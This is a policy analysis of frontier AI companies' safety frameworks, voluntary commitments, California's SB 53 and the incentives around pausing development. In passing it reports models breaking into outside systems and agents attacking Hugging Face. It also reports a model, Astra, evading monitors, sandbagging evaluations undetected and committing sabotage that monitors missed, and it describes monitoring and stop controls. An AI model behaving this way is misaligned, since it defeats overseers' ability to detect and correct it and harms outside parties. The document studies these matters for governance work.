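All of the six signatories except xAI had made similar promises to the Biden administration in 2023. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, and said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations covered much the same issues. The promises outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. This is an advantage of voluntary commitments in a country where each president can cancel the last one's orders.

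Companies kept their voluntary commitments unevenly. Academic researchers scored 16 companies' public conduct against the 2023 list two years later, and the average score was just over half. Most companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so some may have had better security than their scores suggest, but customers and governments could not have known that either.

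The next set of promises came in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The number later rose to 20. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. Companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They could withhold details that would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Each company would decide for itself what was disproportionate.

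In the latest count, Bengio and colleagues found 12 companies with a new or updated framework in 2025. There were 20 signatories, which suggests that more than half kept their promise, though some were late. This is better than nothing, since few companies had any framework before 2024. But publishing a framework is the easiest promise to check, and it is little evidence of whether companies followed what they published.

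In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. The company said it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results, so there was no clear way to settle the dispute.

The promise to give up a dangerous model is harder to assess. OpenAI's halt in September 2026 is one of the few public cases that resemble it, but the company can end the halt whenever it likes.

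Models from several companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, broke into outside systems in 2026. A law would not necessarily have prevented this. Anthropic's audits missed the behaviour, and a law requiring the same audits would have extended them to every company without making them better at finding the problem.

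## What companies have published about deployment, and what they leave open

A company can publish the safety framework it promised and still put off the hard decisions. The leading developers have described which abilities they consider dangerous, how they will respond to each, and who inside the company decides. They have written much less about which test results would stop a release. Some have also kept the right to relax their terms if rivals are less careful.

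### Anthropic and OpenAI

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and the company still used its definitions when it released a new model in September 2026.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; AI able to sabotage high-stakes work; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement |
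| Safeguards | Filters, access controls and protection against theft for weapons; logging, monitoring and alignment tests for automated research | Security controls at High, plus protection against misuse for weapons and hacking; the Critical standard is still to be specified |
| Internal use | Risk Reports cover internal models that add significantly to the risk | Covers major internal agents; a High hacking model needs protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
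| Conditions for halting | Firm promises to delay cover two situations, both of which depend on competitors | No release at High without sufficient safeguards; at Critical, no further development until OpenAI specifies a standard |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group; the board can reverse the decision |
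| Room to change the terms | The board can amend the policy | Leadership can approve amendments, and can relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |

Anthropic's policy includes plans that the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. It also includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that, before rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

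Anthropic's plans for known weapons nearly match its recommendations for developers, and it expects to meet both. The two differ most on automated research. Anthropic thinks the developer of a model that can automate research should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use the model, or a stolen copy, to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for problems, and publish the findings. It does not guarantee that these steps would make such a model safe.

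A model crosses Anthropic's automated research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly the main reason. In Anthropic's example, developers normally achieve a ninefold gain in a year from extra computing power and better methods combined. Doubling the speed would fit two years of gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

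In July, Anthropic clarified that steady overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Its models could therefore do much of the company's research without triggering the second test. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and has revised the definition twice since February.

Anthropic's promises to delay are firm only for models above this threshold. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if every competitor that has one can show strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise applies if it is in a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases. If its argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals are creating anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit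 Trust, an independent body with a say in appointing the board, must also approve.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so employees may have been using the model for weeks before the analysis appears. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers how staff review a model before internal use and how they monitor it afterward. It claims that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Within weeks, Anthropic admitted that its audits had not revealed how badly its models could behave. The misbehaviour it had missed may not have been pervasive in the report's sense, but the admission is a reason to treat such estimates cautiously.

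OpenAI's clause on rivals sets conditions that an outsider could partly check. Before relaxing a safeguard, the company must confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

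### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies wrote the frameworks below in 2025, and later versions may differ.

| | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meta, February 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research, and reasoning that could undermine human control | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, loss of control |
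| Safeguards | A recommended security level for each threshold, and a safety case | Restricted access, security, and measures to lower the risk | Trained refusals and filters |
| Internal use | A safety case before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | Only a small group may use a dangerous model | The numerical limits apply to deployed systems |
| Conditions for halting | No release until the safety case is adequate | No release at the High level; development stops at Critical if Meta cannot reduce the risk | xAI may shut a system down temporarily in an emergency |
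| Who decides | Corporate governance bodies | Senior leaders | Designated risk owners |
| Room to change the terms | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same | The Critical level applies only if the model would uniquely enable an attack | xAI chooses the tests and the limits |

Meta's duty to stop developing a model applies only if the model would "uniquely" help an attacker. If a rival's open model already offered the same help, Meta would have no duty to stop.

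xAI gave more exact numbers than the other companies. It would accept a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. It would also accept one that lied in fewer than half the trials of MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise holds to be true. An outsider with access to the model could check both figures. But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, so a specific plan can still be a poor one.

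### Following one threshold

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking is a useful example because a model, Astra, crossed it in 2026 and OpenAI published updates as this happened.

A model meets the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a goal. The framework's one instruction at that point is that OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

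On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework partly covers this situation, since it also requires extra safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. But its detailed appendices describe safeguards only for High models, so OpenAI had to draw up its own list, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption, and monitoring of all of Astra's work as an agent.

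OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, and let other work continue. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller runs went ahead. Whether this counts as halting development depends on when OpenAI had "specified" a Critical standard, and the framework has no rule for deciding that. OpenAI could argue that its new controls were the standard, but a critic could reply that it was still defining them while training continued.

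The controls were more specific than anything in the framework. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

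OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The company had restarted the large training run four days earlier. In tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also tested whether the models could be tempted to go after forbidden targets, using scenarios based on the hardest tasks in the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face attack. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after the targets in 56% of these tests, and Astra did so in none.

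These are big improvements, but OpenAI's staff are supposed to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, and the framework gives no figures. A reader cannot tell whether 91.5% was a comfortable pass or whether 80% would have been enough. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety practices, raised this problem when the framework came out. Its *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the text better than the old one but "underspecified", because OpenAI generally did not state how much assurance its safeguards had to provide.

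OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage that the internal monitors missed. Under the framework, OpenAI's case for its safeguards must hold up against any such ability, but OpenAI itself decides whether it does. The company pointed out that most of the evidence came from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

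An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on a release like this one. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the decision and the board can reverse it, but no one outside the company has a vote. In 2025, OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In August 2026 it promised a revision, then released Astra 16 days later under the old definitions.

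Because of the framework, OpenAI delayed parts of its best model's development and release for several weeks, and it told the public why. But the framework provided little more than a warning, and OpenAI worked out most of its response after the warning came.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index that gives companies letter grades. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received grades in the D range.

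The area closest to a plan for superintelligence is "existential safety", which covers how a company would keep control of AI at least as capable as people. No company scored above a D in it. The companies' frameworks likewise give the least detail about the most capable systems.

The index has serious limits. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, although it leaves the grading to the panel. The panel relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a company could raise its grade by publishing more without making its models safer, and a careful but secretive company would do badly. A single letter grade also hides large differences between areas. The December 2025 grades came before Anthropic's rewrite and the incidents of 2026, so they are poor evidence of how the companies rank now.

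### What California makes companies publish

California's SB 53 turned some of this voluntary publishing into a legal duty in January 2026. The full duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its models from theft, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of internal use;
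- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with its reasons;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises the risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework, so published promises now have legal force. However, the company still chooses its thresholds and safeguards, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise.

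SB 53 also sets a much lower bar for harm than OpenAI does. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) therefore published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's definitions in separate documents. Some promises in the companies' better-known frameworks may therefore still be voluntary.

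### Bowman's Checklist

In September 2024, Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, published a plan that runs all the way to superhuman AI. He wrote *The Checklist* (2024) as a personal view and stressed that nothing in it was a firm commitment by the company. It has three stages, based on what the company's best models can do:

1. **Preparation.** Models cannot yet replace people in all jobs that can be done remotely. Staff build safeguards that would hold even if a model were trying to cause serious harm, and draft sample safety cases. They also prepare the company to survive a pause of unknown length.
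2. **Roughly human-level AI.** Models do much of the safety research. Staff protect them against the most capable state attackers, perhaps by cutting computers off from outside networks, and consider new evaluations after every significant advance. If they are justifiably very confident in the safeguards, they release a model widely. Otherwise they may offer it only to vetted partners or under especially close monitoring.
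3. **Broadly superhuman AI.** Bowman lists no tasks here, because he thinks a developer that has not solved the main safety problems by this point is unlikely to recover from a major error. He wants institutions with democratic legitimacy to make the remaining decisions.

The *Checklist* has few numbers and no deadlines, so it would not count as a specific deployment plan. But two years before a model crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, Bowman was already able to say what should be ready before each stage and how a release should depend on confidence in the safeguards.

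He also proposed a "LeCun test" for safety policies, named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is sceptical of such dangers. Another company that adopted a good policy would still behave safely, or at least fail very visibly, even if the person in charge thought the worries were mostly nonsense. Anthropic's current policy probably does better on visibility than on safety. A sceptical chief executive could decide that a weak argument was adequate, but would have to publish a Risk Report defending the decision and show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees.

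Bowman built his stages around Anthropic's numbered safety levels, which the company no longer uses to set requirements for future models. The nearest equivalent today is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that the policy requires Anthropic to maintain. Anthropic describes these goals as public targets and "not hard commitments". Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal from February 2026. The company wanted to have, by 1 January 2027, its own method of getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters that did at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses. It declared the goal met on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with five months of the outsiders' results on biological weapons. The goal had a deadline and a clear comparison, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

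### What the companies have added since September

Amodei's call for a slower pace drew support within hours. CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reported the first two endorsements, from Altman and Musk, on 13 September. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the idea that weekend. None of the three said how to do it. Since then, some companies have given much more detail than others.

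Anthropic has gone furthest. It waits 14 days before a new model helps to build the next one. It has also delayed its latest model by six weeks, as *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November. Amodei said the company did this because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough for a more capable model. He also limited employees' use of the model while staff improved their monitoring, so the delay covers internal deployment too. He may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but in Johnson's account he does not say what test result would satisfy him.

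Anthropic may also have put part of its formal policy into effect. The *Financial Times* reported in November that it had, according to a Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

OpenAI has concentrated on training. On 28 September, the day it halted the rollout of a new model, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". At the time, it was still writing the framework that would make this practice a rule.

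OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives more detail on safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. An embedded evaluator could check that figure by timing it. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and in July OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

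The clearest dated promises from Google, Meta and xAI are those they share with the other signatories of the White House Accord. Their roadmaps for technical safety controls are due by 31 December and will be the next chance for Hassabis and Musk to explain what the pacing they endorsed would require of their own companies.

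## Why companies hesitate to commit to detailed plans

Companies that leave the hard parts of their plans open argue that nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards will matter, and that a company that commits to details may lose to one that doesn't. They also say that some details are unsafe to publish and that the public should make the biggest decisions. Legal risk is probably another reason, although companies seldom mention it, and critics suspect that the main motive is money.

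The best-documented case is Anthropic, which withdrew its best-known safety promise in February 2026. Both the company and the employee who led the change explained their reasons at length.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, written in September 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would put matching safeguards in place, and would pause if it couldn't. It described the safeguards for the nearest levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

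The promise always had an exception. As GovAI explains, the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its own rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought Anthropic had bound itself to stop. The company did not correct them.

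Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place | No general promise; firm promises to delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Protecting models from theft by states | Required at higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Outlined for two levels ahead | Outlined for the next level only |
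| AI that could do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Threshold dropped; the next one is a doubling of the speed of AI progress |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals | Not required | Required, but the goals are not binding |

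Anthropic did not explain why it removed nuclear and radiological weapons. It also dropped its references to hacking, which it had assessed but never made a formal category. Four months later, Amodei cited hacking as a reason for stronger laws.

In its announcement, Anthropic said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and by the time a study like that ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the ambiguous results persuaded few people.

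Anthropic also blamed politics, since governments had come to care more about growth and competitiveness than about safety. It doubted that one company could meet the highest requirements. RAND, an American research institute, had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

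In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. In a TIME interview that Futurism quotes, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

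Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), stressing that it was his own. He wrote that unilateral promises to pause had never been a good idea. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without a pause, perhaps of several years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

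Karnofsky's admission is useful, but it supports more than one remedy. Anthropic removed the burdensome consequence of crossing the threshold so that its staff could be more honest about the risk. It could instead have kept the consequence and let someone outside the company judge whether a model had crossed it.

GovAI's researchers disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its policy at first, then warmed to it. They thought it better for a company to admit its constraints than to keep a promise it would not follow. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning, while a Risk Report that admits high risk but defends the release would cause less alarm. They noted that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker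 ones and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Other critics cared more about the broken promise. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz pointed out that Karnofsky had not worked at Anthropic when it made the promises he was now calling a mistake. In a reaction included in the same piece, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never put any faith in the policy.

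In reply to the complaint that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, Karnofsky said that he had started pushing for the change in February 2025 and that it took a year of hard work. Later changes have come faster, and Anthropic published four more versions between February and 8 July 2026. Quick revisions help fix mistakes, but they make the policy harder for outsiders to rely on.

### Not knowing which requirements will matter

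In June 2026 Amodei made the argument from uncertainty. He wrote that if Anthropic sets itself a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, the ones that matter very little are likely to end up "consuming 95% of our compliance efforts", while some of the biggest dangers turn out not to be on the list. He said Anthropic had seen this happen several times. The 95% figure is an illustration, and he offered no measurements to support it.

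Two episodes from Anthropic's history make the general point believable. The old policy led the company to concentrate on a few security measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its computers, which make a very large model slow to steal. Karnofsky thinks this was a pretty good bet, but he worries that it drew effort away from the many small, dull improvements that would have protected Anthropic against a wider range of attacks.

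In the other episode, Anthropic relaxed a testing requirement. It used to require a full round of tests after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of other work.

In a footnote explaining why he had been wary of detailed laws, Amodei pointed out that a company can change a voluntary framework far more easily than a legislature can change a law. This makes uncertainty a weaker excuse for a vague company plan than for a vague law. If a company publishes an exact figure in March and discovers in May that it was wrong, it can publish a better one with an explanation. The mistake would cause some embarrassment and waste some work.

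Anthropic has shown that it can set a precise target without knowing whether it will succeed. It aimed to become as good at finding weaknesses in its filters as the outsiders it pays to look for them. When it set this goal, it called it a research problem and had only "moderate confidence" of success. It met the goal almost three months early.

Companies can make many useful promises without predicting the next danger. GovAI suggests Anthropic could commit to a minimum number of staff or minimum budget for its safety goals. The company could also require its board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability.

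The uncertainty is more serious for systems well beyond today's. Karnofsky notes that some of the main risks may not appear until AI is highly advanced, which makes them hard to study beforehand. A company can't be expected to name a safeguard that nobody has invented, but it could still say who would decide whether to go ahead without one.

### Fear of rivals

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories saw a real risk that AI research done by AI would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical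 and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that point. A copy of the list that a GitHub user made on 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

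The statement is good evidence that many senior people feel this pressure, but weaker evidence that a company could not resist it. Employees who build a dangerous product have a motive to believe that someone else would build it if they stopped.

A simple game shows how the pressure could work. Suppose Companies A and B each choose whether to bind themselves to a detailed plan that would sometimes force them to delay a model. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. Each pair lists Company A's payoff first, then Company B's.

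| | B binds itself | B stays free |
|---|---|---|
| **A binds itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A stays free** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by staying free whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B binds itself, and 1 instead of 0 if B stays free. The same is true for B, so both companies stay free and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by binding themselves. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

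Now suppose a regulator reliably imposes a penalty, *p*, on any company that does not bind itself. If B binds itself, A gets 3 by binding itself too and 4 − *p* by staying free. If B stays free, A gets 0 by binding itself and 1 − *p* by staying free. Binding is better for A in both cases as long as *p* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, for example, A gets 3 rather than 2 in the first case and 0 rather than −1 in the second.

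Reliable enforcement matters as much as the size of the penalty. If the regulator catches only one offender in four, the penalty has to be more than 4 to have the same effect on a company that cares about its average payoff. The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If it applies only to A, A binds itself while B stays free, and A gets 0, less than the 1 it got before there was a regulator. An American company could fear this outcome from a law that did not apply to its Chinese rivals.

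Karnofsky "strongly" thinks that today's race does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity. One way to represent his objection in the game is to assume that B is behind and that an agreement would keep it there, so that B gets 0 instead of 3 when both companies bind themselves. B would then prefer no agreement, and only a penalty above 4 would make binding itself the better choice whatever the other company does. If Karnofsky is right, persuading companies to trust one another will not be enough.

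He also thinks the two promises to delay that Anthropic made conditional on its rivals' behaviour are weak, because Anthropic can rarely know how good its rivals' safeguards are, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He describes them as a way to signal intentions rather than a robust solution to the problem.

The leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. That claim is too strong, since OpenAI put its largest training run on hold in August, Anthropic delayed its latest model in November, and both remained among the leading companies. These delays don't refute the argument about competition, because a company may be able to withstand a delay of a few weeks but not one of a year. They suggest, however, that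 a company could promise a short delay in advance, keep that promise, and survive.

Competition is also a poor explanation for some of the gaps. Unless a company expects to fail a test, it loses little to its rivals by stating which result would count as a failure.

### Promises as legal risk

A specific promise is easier to break than a vague one, and a company that breaks it may face action from a regulator. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive their customers. The FTC would struggle to disprove a company's claim that its AI is "responsible", but it could much more easily disprove a claim that an outside team runs ten tests before every release if the team had run only eight.

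The risk became more concrete in 2026. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October) reported that the FTC was investigating both companies for possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has not announced any finding against either company.

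When a company sells shares to the public, investors can also sue it over misleading statements in its prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic had filed its prospectus with the US securities regulator by late October. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer "we aim to" over "we will".

None of this explains the February rewrite well. The FTC's inquiry began in the summer, and Anthropic did not mention lawsuits among its reasons. California's SB 53 is the more likely legal influence because it had already given published frameworks legal force, but there is no direct evidence that it affected the rewrite.

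A company can also reduce its legal risk without being vague by stating what it does now, announcing changes before they take effect, and admitting when it falls short. The lawsuits it should fear are mostly about saying one thing and doing another. The risk of such a lawsuit is part of what makes a promise valuable to customers. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

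Antitrust law is a separate problem because it restricts agreements between competitors. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, wrote that coordinating a slowdown "comes with a host of eg antitrust issues". But a plan that a company writes for itself is not an agreement with anyone, so antitrust law is no reason not to write one. Promises that depend on what rivals do are legally riskier, because a prosecutor might read them as an invitation to make a deal, though Anthropic has published promises of that kind.

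### Details that could help attackers and competitors

Some parts of a plan are dangerous to publish. Details of how a company guards its models could help a thief steal them, and knowing which questions the filters miss could help someone make a weapon. A description of a training method could save a competitor months of work. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove material from its public Risk Reports for reasons that include protecting public safety, trade secrets or privacy, and complying with the law.

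The usual way to handle confidential information is to show the full version to someone trusted to keep it private. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer receives a nearly complete report, then comments publicly on the company's reasoning and on whether it removed too much from the public version. The reviewer may not reveal confidential details such as the model's design, cost or size, but is otherwise free to criticise. However, version 3.0 of the policy required this review only when a report covered a model that could double the speed of AI progress and the public version left out important information.

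Karnofsky says the threshold is high because outside review is risky and untested. A reviewer with access to secrets has great credibility, and a company that thinks the review is unfair cannot easily argue back without revealing those secrets. Suitable reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. He concedes that the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower and says the company lacked the time to refine it.

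These difficulties are real, but they apply to only some of the missing details. An attacker learns nothing useful from the name of the committee that can stop a release, or from most pass marks. If OpenAI had said beforehand that Astra must refuse at least 90% of forbidden hacking requests, an attacker would have learned no more than from the 91.5% refusal rate it published afterward.

### Who has the right to decide

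Some people at the companies say that decisions about powerful AI are not theirs to make. Altman told the UN Security Council much the same. Amodei wrote in June that AI may soon be too powerful to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Anthropic's scaling policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

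If Anthropic alone decided how much risk of a catastrophe was acceptable, it would be deciding for billions of people who had no vote. This is a fair reason for a company to refuse to make the final decision. A detailed plan might also make things worse if legislators copied it into law without much thought.

But a company makes these decisions every time it releases a model, whether or not it has written down how it makes them. Publishing a draft would at least give the public something to reject or amend. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, agrees that decisions about pace should go through democratic processes. He adds that such decisions "are impossible if the public and policymakers don't have the information". He wants companies to disclose more about training, internal use and safeguards. His argument supports publishing more detailed plans, which governments would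 be free to overrule.

### The critics' account

Karpf thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern about safety. By September, Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was boasting of a $30 trillion market for its products. Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they hinder it.

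Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, from early 2026, makes a related complaint about an earlier Amodei essay. Amodei had warned that AI powerful enough to cause catastrophes might be only a year or two away, yet he wanted to start with transparency laws, and California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass one. That criticism is now out of date, because Amodei has since asked for much stronger laws. Transformer also argued that selling shares would weaken Anthropic's governance, even though Amodei wanted AI companies to be well governed. This criticism is more pressing now that Anthropic has filed its prospectus.

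Jacob Coxon was a researcher at Anthropic when he signed the July statement. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that he resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His warning deserves attention because he had inside knowledge and gave up a well-paid job, but it does not establish why the companies behaved as they did. By signing the statement, he had also accepted that competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone, and a company under that pressure can still behave irresponsibly.

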